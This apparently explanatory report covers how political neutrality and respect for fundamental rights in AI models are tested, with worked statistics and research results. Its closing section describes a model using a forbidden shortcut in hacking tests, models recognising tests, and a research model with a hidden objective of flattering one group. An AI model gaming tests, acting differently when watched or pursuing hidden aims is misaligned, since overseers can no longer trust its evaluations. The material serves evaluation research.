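| GSA final clause, October 2026 | No express ban on partisan judgements; "reasonable efforts" on accuracy and objectivity | The government may run automated assessments | Suspension at any time; decommissioning costs capped at 25% of the affected order |

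M-26-04 still requires contracts to address neutrality, so an agency that buys through GSA may need to add its own terms. *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) reports that Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, welcomed the final clause. She thought the changes reflected how unworkable the requirement was, but recognised that the order limits what GSA can remove.

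The Pentagon has since issued its own guidance on the two principles in a memo to its acquisition leaders (Harper, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, 23 October 2026). A vendor that sells the same model to the Department of Energy, the Pentagon and a civilian agency could therefore have to meet three different sets of terms.

### How evaluators measure political bias

The usual method is to give a model two requests that differ only in their political direction and compare the answers. An evaluation of this kind has several steps:

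1. The evaluators choose the topics and write the mirrored prompts. One prompt might request a persuasive essay for stricter gun laws, and its partner an equally persuasive essay against them. The set should include other tasks too, such as summaries, jokes and factual questions.
2. They put each prompt to the model in a fresh conversation, with the instructions and tools it will have in use. They repeat the prompts, since answers vary.
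3. A grader, usually another language model, compares the two answers using a written guide. It checks whether both have similar depth, evidence and enthusiasm. If one essay argues confidently and the other opens with three paragraphs of warnings, the pair is uneven. The evaluators also swap the order of the answers, because some graders prefer whichever they read first.
4. They count refusals separately. A model that refuses both requests treats them equally but is of no use to either person, while a model that refuses only one is plainly uneven.
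5. They check the grader. People with different politics grade a sample without seeing the grader's verdicts, and a model from another developer grades the same pairs. If the graders disagree often, the evaluators have to correct for grading errors before they rely on the score.

Mirrored prompts mostly test whether a model helps both sides equally well. They are less useful for finding out what opinions it offers in response to a neutral question, such as whether the minimum wage should rise. The Energy Department's clause concerns default behaviour, so a contractor would need to test the model with neutral questions as well.

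### What developers and independent researchers found

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (October 2025) uses about 500 prompts on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions, ranging from charged liberal through neutral to charged conservative wording. A grader model scored each answer from 0 to 1 on five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more fully, and refusing without good reason.

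OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than their predecessors. Bias appeared mainly in answers to emotionally charged prompts, and charged liberal prompts reduced the models' objectivity more than charged conservative ones did. The company estimated from a sample of real traffic that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers showed signs of political bias. That percentage covers all answers, including recipes and computer code. If 1% of answers were political, the rate among those could be up to a hundred times higher.

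In *Measuring political bias in Claude* (November 2025), Anthropic tested models on 1,350 pairs of mirrored prompts across 150 topics and nine kinds of task. The grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, rated 95% of Claude Opus 4.1's response pairs and 94% of its own as even-handed. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, xAI's Grok 4 96%, OpenAI's GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. All these companies have since released newer models, so the figures are mainly useful for understanding the method.

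The same evaluation also measured how often a model acknowledged the opposing view. Opus 4.1 did so in 46% of its answers and Sonnet 4.5 in 28%, although their even-handedness scores were almost the same. An agency that wanted a model to present both sides would have had a clear reason to prefer Opus 4.1, but it could not have learned this from the even-handedness scores alone.

Both companies graded their own products with their own models, which is a weakness. Anthropic partly addressed this by having GPT-5 grade the same answers. GPT-5 agreed with Sonnet 4.5 on 92% of them, whereas human graders agreed with one another on only 85%. This shows that the two models graded consistently, but models with similar training could also make the same mistakes. Anthropic published its prompts and grading instructions, so a buyer can repeat the test with another grader. The buyer should also write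 some new prompts, because a developer can train on the published ones.

In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), an independent study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, about 10,000 Americans judged answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. Participants saw a left-leaning slant in nearly all the models, and on many questions Democrats saw it too. They perceived less slant when the researchers instructed the models to be neutral. These findings may be consistent with Anthropic's high scores, because a model can write equally good essays for both sides and still lean when it answers an open question. The study measured perceived slant, and an accurate answer can seem slanted to someone who disagrees with it.

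Questionnaires are a cheaper but poor way to test a model's political neutrality. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), Röttger and colleagues gave models the statements from a popular online political quiz. The models' positions changed when they could answer freely instead of having to choose an option, and also when the wording changed slightly. A vendor's quiz result is therefore very weak evidence that its model would draft a neutral briefing for an agency.

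### Testing for state narratives

NIST's testing centre, CAISI, has tested for a different kind of political bias. In September 2025, it compared models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with American models on questions sensitive for the Chinese Communist Party. It reported that the DeepSeek models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading party narratives as the American models.

This test compares answers with a list of claims that the evaluators consider false or misleading, so it needs no mirrored prompts. It therefore measures truthfulness more than neutrality. The ratio is hard to interpret alone, since 4% against 1% and 40% against 10% are both fourfold differences. The choice of claims also limits the conclusion, because a test of only Chinese government claims can't show whether a model repeats American or Russian ones.

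Test results can also depend on the language used. CAISI later found that Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot, censored its answers heavily in Chinese but much less in English. An agency that tested such a model only in English could miss most of the censorship. M-26-04 says that some benchmarks need to compare several languages, but leaves that to the agency. Many leading Chinese models have downloadable weights, and if an agency obtains one under a free, open-source licence, the memo requires no contract terms on truthfulness.

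### A high score with a consistent lean

Suppose a vendor tests its model on 400 mirrored pairs and the grader rates 380 as even-handed. The score is 95%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 92% to 97%. The vendor puts the score on the first page of its bid.

The other 20 pairs are uneven, and 15 of them favour the same side. If the model had no lean, each uneven pair would be as likely to favour one side as the other, like the toss of a coin. A sign test gives the probability of a split at least this lopsided. Of the 2^20 = 1,048,576 equally likely sequences, those with 15 or more pairs on one particular side number

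15,504 + 4,845 + 1,140 + 190 + 20 + 1 = 21,700

That is a probability of about 0.021. Because either side could have been the favoured one, the two-sided p-value is twice as large, about 0.04. This is below the usual threshold of 0.05, so the result is evidence of a lean, even though the score is 95%.

The lean is small. The model favours one side in 3.75% of pairs and the other in 1.25%, a difference of 2.5 percentage points. The evidence is also fragile, because the p-value would have been about 0.12 if the grader had given one of the 15 pairs to the other side. The test also assumes that the pairs are independent. If nine of the 15 concern immigration, the model may have a problem with that topic rather than a general lean, and the vendor should look at it first.

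Suppose a rival model scores 90%, with its 40 uneven pairs split 20 to 20. It treats individual users unequally twice as often as the first model, but it shows no overall preference. M-26-04 doesn't settle which model is more neutral. An agency whose staff each rely on single answers might prefer the first model, and one that publishes thousands of answers to the public might prefer the second. The Energy Department's clause prohibits systematic favouring, so the first vendor faces the greater risk of breaching it.

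Neither result shows whether a developer intended any lean. To investigate that, the agency would have to read the first vendor's training instructions for the topics where the uneven pairs cluster. An agency should request the direction and topic of every uneven pair along with the score, and decide before the test how large a lean it will accept.

### The debate over neutrality

The administration's case starts from failures that users had seen. The order describes an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders, and another model that refused to celebrate the achievements of white people while doing so for others. It doesn't name the developers, but the first description matches Google's Gemini, which temporarily stopped generating images of people in February 2024. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025)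 quotes Trump as saying at the signing that Americans "do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models". The order states more calmly that the government should be hesitant to regulate private models but is obliged not to buy ones that sacrifice accuracy to an ideology.

People who dislike the order's language could accept much of this. A civil servant who uses a model to summarise public comments needs it to treat both sides fairly, whichever party is in power. Critics mostly dispute whether anyone can define neutrality well enough to put it in a contract.

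Evaluators who use mirrored prompts have to choose a midpoint. A position halfway between the two main American parties on healthcare would be well to the right in most of Europe, and the midpoint moves as the parties do. The choice of topics matters too, since a set with many questions about policing may give a different result from one about trade. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible, But Here Is How to Approximate It* (Fisher and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers can still come closer to neutrality in practical ways. This seems reasonable, since people can recognise a biased judge even though no court is perfectly impartial. A vendor can publish its topics and have people from both parties review them, and the result will then be neutral relative to a baseline that others can inspect.

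Truth and balance can also conflict. If a user requests one essay arguing that vaccines cause autism and another arguing that they don't, a model that writes two equally convincing factual essays is even-handed but misleading. The memo doesn't rank its two principles. Training a model to be truthful may also shift it politically. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024), Fulay and colleagues trained models to score true statements above false ones and found that these models also tended to score left-leaning statements above right-leaning ones. They couldn't rule out that the data sets contained subtle political cues, so the result doesn't show that left-leaning statements are more likely to be true.

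Evaluators can avoid most of this conflict by checking answers to factual questions against evidence and using mirrored prompts only for disputes about values, such as how to weigh liberty against safety. Some questions are hard to classify as one or the other. The order lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the concepts it associates with DEI, but researchers study both and disagree about the evidence. A model that summarised this research accurately could satisfy the first principle and still look ideological to an official who had read the order closely.

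This raises the concern that the state may be steering speech. Corynne McSherry, of the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, told Will that the phrase "unsolicited ideological content" could become code for views the government rejects. Quinn Anex-Ries, of the Center for Democracy & Technology, thought the softened GSA clause still left officials some room to put political pressure on vendors, but was much less open to abuse than the earlier drafts.

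The government has wide freedom to choose what it buys, and a vendor can decline to sell. But developers usually sell one underlying model to everyone, so a change made to satisfy an agency may also reach the public. In 2013, the Supreme Court ruled that the government could not make American groups adopt a policy against prostitution in return for AIDS funding, because the condition governed their speech outside the funded programme. A developer could try a similar argument if an agency demanded changes to its general model. The argument would be weaker if the agency only wanted a separate system prompt for its own staff.

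Law360's *Groups Can't Freeze Order Mandating Contractor DEI Rule* reports that a federal judge in Maryland refused to block a related order, which requires contractors to disavow "racially discriminatory DEI activities", because its challengers had not shown that it probably violates free speech. That order concerns what contractors do, not what their models write, so the ruling is only a rough guide here.

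The administration's best reply is that Order 14319 lets a vendor disclose its judgements instead of removing them. The order directed the budget office to avoid being too prescriptive and to let vendors comply with the neutrality principle by disclosing system prompts, specifications or evaluations. A developer could therefore keep a controversial rule, publish it and let the agency decide. Secret benchmarks undermine this reply, because a vendor can't disclose its position on a standard it hasn't seen. An agency has good reason to keep its test questions secret, but not its definition of "ideological content" or its pass mark, which it could publish without revealing the questions.

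## Turning a legal requirement into a test

Testers can check political neutrality by comparing a model's answers to the same request from two opposing sides. The EU Code of Practice's one example of misalignment with human values, "disregard for fundamental rights", doesn't provide a similar comparison. The EU's Charter sets out rights and principles in 50 articles, and the Code doesn't specify which of them to test, what counts as disregard, or how much is too much. The developer has to decide all of this before a test can produce a number.

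### From a phrase to a number

Suppose the developer of a general chatbot decides to test for age discrimination, because users often ask the chatbot whom to hire. It could proceed as follows:

1. Choose a right. Article 21 of the Charter forbids discrimination on several grounds, including age. Other rights need their own tests, since a model may respect one right and not another.
2. Define violations that a grader can observe. Here, the model commits a violation if it advises against an applicant because of their age, or because of something that stands in for age, such as a graduation year, when the law gives no reason to consider it. "Disregard" suggests more than a slip, so misreading a date of birth doesn't count.
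3. Write scenarios in which the model could violate the right. For example, a café owner pastes in notes on four applicants, with their ages mentioned in passing, and asks which two to interview. In some versions the owner adds that the team is young. A few scenarios include a lawful age limit, such as a minimum age for serving alcohol, to catch a model that simply ignores age.
4. Fix the scoring rule before seeing any answers. One violation anywhere in a conversation makes the whole conversation a violation, and refusals go in a separate column. The rule also states the highest acceptable rate.
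5. Sample the scenarios at random from a pool that resembles real use, and run each in a fresh conversation with the chatbot's normal settings.
6. Grade the conversations. Lawyers grade some of them independently of one another, a language model grades all of them, and the developer compares the results.
7. Report the rate, its margin of error, and the situations it covers.

The definition in step 2 misses cases where a model ranks older applicants lower but gives some other reason, or none. To detect these, the developer needs pairs of applications that differ only in age. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) uses this design for race, with 24,024 pairs of CVs for each model. It reports a callback gap, which is the percentage of "yes" answers for CVs with white-sounding names minus the percentage for CVs with Black-sounding names. Such a gap can show that a model favors one group across thousands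 of decisions, but not which individual decisions were discriminatory. The developer therefore needs both the step 2 measure and the callback gap, and should report them separately.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property it is said to measure. *STONIC* (2026), a method for profiling models' values, draws on earlier advice that researchers should name the construct, the proxy, the operationalisation and the scope. In this example, the construct is disregard for the right to equal treatment regardless of age. The proxy is age-based advice about applicants. The operationalisation is the set of scenarios and the scoring rule, and the scope might be hiring advice in English and German. A developer that published the result as a score for "respect for fundamental rights" would greatly overstate what it had measured.

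In *UDHRBench*, Raad, Morssy and colleagues (2026) followed similar steps for the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. They wrote 1,124 questions covering its 30 articles, put them to four chatbots and labelled each answer as aligned, partially aligned, misaligned or not applicable. They marked 11.2% of ChatGPT's answers as misaligned, compared with 35.8% of Gemini's and 42.1% of Grok's. They designed the questions to provoke failures and leave little room for evasion, so these figures are not estimates of how often the chatbots go wrong in ordinary use.

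The labellers agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.80, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This shows that they applied a rule consistently, but the rule may still be wrong. The same people wrote the questions and judged the answers, and some of their labels are open to legal challenge. One question asked whether detention could be justified for a person who had made credible public death threats but had not been violent. Grok and Gemini supported detention with judicial oversight, and Raad and colleagues marked both as misaligned with Article 9. But that article forbids "arbitrary" detention, and the European Convention on Human Rights allows detention in some circumstances to prevent an offence, so a European court might well agree with the chatbots.

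Without a clear rule, graders may disagree. In *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (2025), annotators disagreed about whether reluctance to have drug addicts as neighbours violates human rights or is a personal preference, and the researchers turned to an expert for the final label. A developer should collect borderline cases like this in a pilot, have lawyers decide them, and add the decisions to the grading guide before the main test.

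### Legal text, model specification or public opinion

The developer also has to choose a standard to test the model against. Raad and colleagues argue for legal text because governments negotiated it across cultures, whereas measures such as toxicity and helpfulness tend to reflect one culture's assumptions. Legal text is also the standard a regulator is most likely to use.

Human rights law applies mostly to governments, though. The Charter binds EU institutions, and member states when they apply EU law, so a tester has to work out what it would require of someone giving hiring advice. Ordinary employment law is often more precise. Only a few Charter rights, such as freedom from torture, are absolute. Article 52 allows restrictions on the others if they are proportionate and set out in law, so a scoring rule that treated every restriction as a violation would be legally wrong.

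The choice between human rights texts may matter less. Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, gave 11 models 144 scenarios, in eight languages, in which a government restricts a right in the Universal Declaration. When they wrote new scenarios based on the European Convention, the pattern of answers was fairly similar, with a correlation of 0.66. (A correlation of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 means no relationship.)

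A model specification is usually more precise than a human rights treaty about how a chatbot should behave. *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (2025) tests for 16 values drawn partly from OpenAI's and Anthropic's specifications. However, the developer writes the specification and may leave a right out. Specifications can also be contradictory or vague. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found such faults by looking for situations where models behave differently from one another. A low score may therefore reflect a fault in the specification rather than in the model.

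The argument for using public opinion is that the people a model affects should have some say in how it behaves, particularly where the law doesn't cover the behavior. But a majority may support restricting a minority's rights, and rights exist partly to prevent that. It is also unclear which public to ask when people use a chatbot in a hundred countries.

Testers should interpret the phrase in the Code using legal text first, because the Code itself refers to fundamental rights. Comparing the result with the specification still helps find the cause of a failure. If the model discriminates by age even though the specification forbids it, the training has failed, but if the specification permits it, the developer has to rewrite the specification. Public opinion can help testers choose realistic scenarios and find disputed cases.

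### Comparing the instruments

Testers have five main instruments for investigating a model's values.

| Instrument | Use in the age example | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | Ask the model how far it agrees that employers may prefer younger staff | Cheap, and easy to compare with surveys of people | Measures stated values, which may not match conduct |
| Benchmark | Put a fixed set of hiring dilemmas to the model and score its answers | Repeatable, and allows comparisons between models | The questions may end up in training data |
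| Simulated task with tools | Have the model sort applications in a mock personnel system, and log its actions | Records conduct, including actions nobody asked for | Expensive to build, and the model may recognise the simulation |
| Automated auditor | Have another model play a manager who gradually hints at wanting younger staff | Explores long conversations and can find unexpected failures | The failure rate depends on how hard the auditor pushes |
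| Analysis of real use | Search a sample of real hiring conversations for age-based advice | The conditions are real | Possible only after release; raises privacy problems, and usually only the developer has the data |

An automated auditor is best at finding problems. If it gets a model to discriminate in 40 of 200 conversations, the developer knows that the failure exists and which kinds of pressure bring it out. But the developer doesn't know how often real users apply that pressure, so the 20% doesn't estimate how often the model will discriminate in use. A sensible order is to let the auditor explore, turn what it finds into fixed scenarios, and then measure the failure rate on new scenarios. After release, the developer can check the estimate against real conversations, as OpenAI did for political bias.

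For a chatbot that only gives advice, a benchmark of realistic conversations may be enough. If the developer also sells the model as an agent that can reject job applicants by email, the developer needs to test it on simulated tasks, because the model might give good advice about equal treatment and then filter applications by graduation year, a proxy for age, to save time.

### Whether stated values predict conduct

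Questionnaires would be the easiest way to assess a model if its answers predicted its conduct. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested this with 12 models and nine sets of behavioural tests, on subjects such as demographic bias, giving in to pushback and lying under pressure. They asked each model how often it would show a given behaviour in each kind of situation, then compared its answers with its measured behaviour. The average correlation was 0.04, so the answers were almost useless for predicting what the models did.

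Showing the models the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24. But when Blandfort and Pawar, still showing the questions, asked about "capable AI agents in general" instead of about the models themselves, the correlation was 0.28. The models seemed to rely on general knowledge of how AI assistants behave rather than special knowledge of themselves. They also predicted rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

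*Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) found a somewhat stronger but still weak link between models' stated values and their choices. Ten models answered a standard psychological questionnaire about ten values, then chose between courses of action in 3,000 everyday dilemmas taken from Reddit. The correlation between their answers and their choices was 0.32. It was 0.41 for the 47 people who completed a similar exercise, so people show a gap too. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026), which used 4,941 scenarios, found that having a model reason first doesn't close the gap.

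A model's preferences can predict its behavior well when the behavior closely resembles the question used to measure them. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute had five models choose between pairs drawn from 72 possible donation recipients. In separate conversations, users asked the same models where to donate. The models' advice correlated with their preferences at 0.94 to 0.98, and they refused more often when asked about recipients they liked less. But when the researchers told the models that good work on a complex task would benefit a particular recipient, the researchers found no evidence that preferences affected performance.

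Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, found the same limit in writing tasks. They ranked each of seven models' preferences among outcomes such as saving lives in different countries. The rankings were coherent enough to predict about 94% of the choices the researchers had held back. The models then wrote essays, translations and other texts for a fictional competition whose sponsor would fund either an outcome they preferred or one they didn't. Judges who couldn't see the sponsor's promise preferred the text written for the favoured outcome 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. Urging the models to do well produced the better text 76.8% of the time, so the judges could detect differences in quality.

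For the hiring example, these results suggest that a stated preference for younger workers might well predict biased recommendations, but would be poor evidence of whether an agent would write worse references for older applicants. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that preferences from separate elicitation tasks did not consistently account for the models' behaviour in strategic settings, where the outcome depends on what others decide.

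Observing behaviour can still mislead if the test scenarios are a poor match for real use. Blandfort and Pawar also had a model invent new scenarios from a description of each test, then measured behaviour in them. Behaviour in the new scenarios had an average correlation of only 0.14 with behaviour in the original test, although the figure was 0.56 for tests of seriously misaligned agents. A developer that tests its chatbot on invented café owners should therefore check some of the results against real hiring conversations.

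### Whether scores survive rewording

A score is also weak evidence if it changes when a tester rephrases the question without changing its meaning. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave five leading models 180 questions from international opinion surveys. Reversing the order of the answer options, or having the models reply with a number instead of words, often shifted the answers by more than the typical difference between countries in the human surveys.

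The same researchers also tested the five models on a hiring task. They had a model rewrite cover letters in contrasting cultural styles, such as individualist and collectivist, then measured which version the five models favored. The results depended on whether the models compared two letters or rated each separately, how many points the rating scale had, and whether the prompt described the model as a hiring manager or a career coach. Asking for reasons before the rating significantly changed the results for three of the six cultural dimensions.

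Khan and colleagues' best-known example revisits an earlier study's finding that GPT-4o valued human lives differently depending on nationality. They reproduced the general finding with a four-point scale that had no neutral option. When they added a neutral midpoint, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison between 11 countries.

The forced-choice result may still be meaningful. A tool that has to rank applicants can't answer "no preference", so a lean that appears only under forced choice could affect who gets an interview. For a chatbot that can decline to choose, the test with a midpoint is a closer match. The developer should use the format that matches the product and report the results from other formats too.

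The answer format can determine whether a model's stated and revealed values appear to match. Mahajan and colleagues compared the two in 24 models. When both tests required a choice, the correlation for one large Llama model was about 0.2. It rose to about 0.7 when only the stated-values test allowed neutral answers, because this removed comparisons in which the model had no clear preference. When both tests allowed neutral answers, the correlation fell to near zero or below for many models. A developer could therefore try all three versions and publish only the most favourable result.

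Samway and colleagues found large differences between languages. On a five-point scale of support for restricting rights, the average score for GPT-3.5, now a very old model, was 2.82 in Spanish and 4.6 in Hindi. They also compared the models with four human annotators on 20 scenarios. On a rating scale, no model differed significantly from the annotators, but in free answers nine of the 11 did, mostly by accepting more restrictions. Four people are too few to represent any public, but the contrast suggests that the answer format can change a test's result.

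*Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (2026) describes how even reversing the numbers attached to the answer options on a moral questionnaire can change a model's scores. The researchers average the scores from the two versions but don't claim that the average is more accurate.

Effects of this size can hide the bias a tester is looking for. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes a replication by Vohra and Ravikiran, who used hiring, lending and medical triage applications that differed only in the name. None of their 36 planned comparisons showed a significant difference after correction for multiple comparisons. Having the model rank applications instead of rating them had an effect comparable to that of changing the names.

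Khan and colleagues recommend that researchers register their plans before running a test, as many social scientists do, and have others try to disprove the result. For the age test, the developer could choose five wordings in advance, run them all, and publish the lowest and highest violation rates along with the average. If the rates are 0.2%, 0.3%, 0.3%, 0.4% and 4%, the average of about 1% is not close to any of them, and the developer should investigate the wording that produced the 4% rate.

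### The objection that models have no stable values

Khan and colleagues go further, concluding from these results that a model's stated preferences are "largely constructed responses to specific elicitation paradigms". The test may create the preference it is meant to measure. If this is generally true, a score for a model's values reflects the design of the test more than the model itself.

There is good evidence on the other side. Huang and colleagues ran their dilemmas with five different wordings, and the results varied by only 2.5% on average, compared with 9.3% for the questionnaire. Slama and colleagues measured preferences through pairwise choices and through a single ranking, and the two sets of results correlated at 0.91 to 0.92. In *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, the values that models showed in 3,000 dilemmas also predicted risky behaviour on a separate benchmark.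 Slama and colleagues point out that this last result compares models with one another. It may help a buyer choose between two models, but it doesn't establish that one model's values predict what it will do from case to case.

More capable models may also be more coherent. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave models decisions about kidney disease screening, a social deduction game and social science experiments, and posed each case in 16 different ways. For the most capable models, a single degree of belief inferred from some of the answers predicted the others well, but this worked much less well for weaker models. The study is evidence against the idea that language models are too incoherent to have any stable dispositions, though it concerns beliefs about facts, and a model could have coherent beliefs but erratic values. Khan and colleagues' results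 come from 2024 models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The evidence as a whole suggests that stability varies with the model, the topic and the kind of test, so a tester has to measure it each time. If a priority changes with the wording, format or setting, the tester should report that the model has no stable priority on that question. An employer would want to know this too, because the model's treatment of older applicants might then depend on how a recruiter phrases a request.

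A developer can also measure violations without settling the question. A careless typist has no stable preference for particular mistakes, but an employer can still count the errors per page. Similarly, the developer can estimate how often its chatbot gives age-based advice under realistic conditions, even if the cause is noise. Khan and colleagues say that their work does not show that evaluations of cultural alignment are fundamentally invalid.

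### What existing benchmarks cover

COMPL-AI, which ETH Zurich, the research institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow AI released in October 2024, was an early attempt to find out whether existing benchmarks already covered the law, which would save developers a lot of work. It translated the AI Act into technical requirements, matched these with existing benchmarks and tested 12 models. The work revealed weaknesses in the models, including in fairness and robustness, and in the benchmarks themselves. Developers can still borrow its tests, but they shouldn't treat its list of requirements as current, because the original mapping is older than both the final Code of Practice and the Omnibus.

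In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) examined how well common benchmarks cover the Code's list of capabilities and propensities. They collected 194,955 questions from six benchmarks and had the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash decide which items on the list each question tested. On a sample of 597 questions, its decisions agreed well with those of human experts.

On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned hallucination and 31.2% concerned reliability. These percentages overlap because a question can count towards several items. No question tested whether a model can evade human oversight, replicate itself or carry out AI research, or whether it tends to collude with other models. Only 15 questions concerned power-seeking or resistance to changes in goals.

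The coverage of values was poor too. Prandi and colleagues treated misalignment with human intent or values as one item and counted 813 questions on it, but most of these were philosophy exam questions that tested knowledge of ethical theories rather than how a model behaves. About 56,000 questions tested for bias, but 96.4% of them came from a single benchmark that covers nine protected characteristics.

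Even some of the apparent coverage is doubtful. Most of the hallucination questions come from MMLU, a large test of academic knowledge, where a wrong answer may only mean that the model didn't know. Gemini also classified 1,852 questions from Humanity's Last Exam as tests of a tendency to use capabilities harmfully. That classification is hard to believe because the benchmark consists of very difficult academic questions, and humans checked only 30 of its questions.

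The study's main limitation is its selection of benchmarks. Prandi and colleagues concentrated on those that five large developers commonly reported, and left out most specialised safety tests and private evaluations by outside groups. The zeros therefore describe what developers were publishing in 2025, and suitable tests may exist elsewhere. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, cites a survey of 144 safety evaluations that includes tests for power-seeking and flattery of users. Vanschoren cautions that many cover only very specific behaviours, and many use questions written by language models, which can be unreliable.

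More recent work has concentrated on organising the evidence. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) maps eight dimensions, including safety, fairness and human oversight, to EU requirements and other standards. It reports a separate result for each dimension, with a margin of error, so that a high score for capability can't hide a low one for fairness. Under one of its veto rules, a system that takes unsafe actions in at least 20% of cases gets the lowest safety grade whatever its other safety results. A limit of 20% would be far too lenient for most rights, and the framework still needs testing in real deployments. For now, a developer that wants evidence on whether a model disregards fundamental rights will have to write much of its own test.

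### What no violations in 3,000 trials means

Suppose the developer runs its age test on 3,000 conversations and finds no violations. The true rate could be zero, but it could also be low enough for 3,000 trials to miss. If the true rate is p, the probability of seeing no violations is (1 − p)^3,000. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^3,000 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3,000) ≈ 0.001, or 0.1%

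If a test finds no violations, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives an approximate 95% upper confidence bound on the violation rate. If users have 10 million similar conversations a day, a rate of 0.1% would mean 10,000 violations a day. To reduce the bound to 100 violations a day, the developer would need about 300,000 trials without a violation.

The bound is valid only if the trials resemble real use. Repeating a scenario adds less information than testing a new one. In the extreme case, where each of 300 scenarios gives the same result all ten times, the bound would be about 1%.

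Choosing scenarios well can greatly reduce the number of trials needed. Suppose that 1% of conversations involve a user who hints at wanting younger staff, and the developer has good evidence that almost all violations happen in those conversations. If it runs all 3,000 trials on them and finds no violations, the upper bound of 0.1% applies to 100,000 conversations a day instead of 10 million, which gives at most about 100 violations a day from this source. The developer still needs some trials of ordinary conversations, in case it is wrong about where violations happen.

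### Correcting for an imperfect grader

These figures also assume that the grader makes no mistakes. A grader's sensitivity is the share of real violations that it flags, and its specificity is the share of acceptable outputs that it correctly leaves alone. Suppose a language model with 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity flags 3% of outputs. The estimated true rate is:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

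= (0.03 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.01 / 0.88 ≈ 0.011, or 1.1%

Out of 10,000 outputs, about 114 would be real violations, and the grader would catch about 102 of them. It would also wrongly flag about 198 of the 9,886 acceptable outputs. Roughly two out of three flags would be false alarms, so a developer that published the raw 3% flag rate would overstate how often the model commits violations.

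The reliability of the correction depends on how accurately the developer has estimated the grader's accuracy. If the grader wrongly flagged 10 of the 500 acceptable outputs used to measure its specificity, the 95% confidence interval for the false alarm rate runs from about 1.1% to 3.6%. The estimated true rate of violations would be about 2.1% at the lower end and zero at the upper end, where false alarms alone could account for every flag.

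When violations are rare, a better approach is to have people check every flagged output, which would be about 90 in a test of 3,000 conversations. They should also check a random sample of the unflagged outputs to estimate how many violations the grader missed. Reviewing the flags matters even when a developer reports no violations. A grader with 98% specificity would flag about 60 of 3,000 acceptable conversations, so someone must have reviewed and rejected those flags. The developer's report should explain who did so and on what grounds.

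The correction requires the judge's sensitivity and specificity separately, so a single accuracy score isn't enough. Raad and colleagues report an F1 score of 89.8% for their automated judge, but F1 combines two kinds of error in one figure. Sensitivity can also vary with the kind of violation. Most of the misaligned answers in their study argued from efficiency, statistics or risk, without open hostility to anyone's rights. A judge that catches nine out of ten crude refusals to hire older people may miss most of the answers that recommend "someone with a longer runway", so the developer should measure its sensitivity on those as well.

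## Testing a model that may know it is being tested

A developer that has run 3,000 conversations without a violation, and has checked its grader, may still have a misleading result. The model may have recognised the conversations as a test and behaved differently because of it, a problem known as evaluation awareness. It may also have a hidden objective, an aim that guides its behaviour but that it doesn't reveal, and the test may never have created a situation where that aim matters. The EU's Code of Practice requires developers to limit deception in testing but largely leaves the choice of methods to them.

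OpenAI faced this difficulty with GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. It gave the model extremely hard hacking exercises and planted an easier but forbidden route to the answer in the surrounding test equipment. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attempt to use the forbidden route in 55.4% of runs at maximum effort, while Astra never did. However, Astra's written reasoning discussed how it would be graded much more often in this test than in ordinary coding work, mostly by considering whether the exercise was impossible on purpose. OpenAI cautions that this result does not establish that Astra would respect every boundary in real use.

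A test can miss a hidden objective even if the model never suspects it is being tested. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026) describes a research model that gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treats everybody else normally. A thousand test conversations would not reveal this behavior if none of them included such a researcher.

### How often models recognise a test

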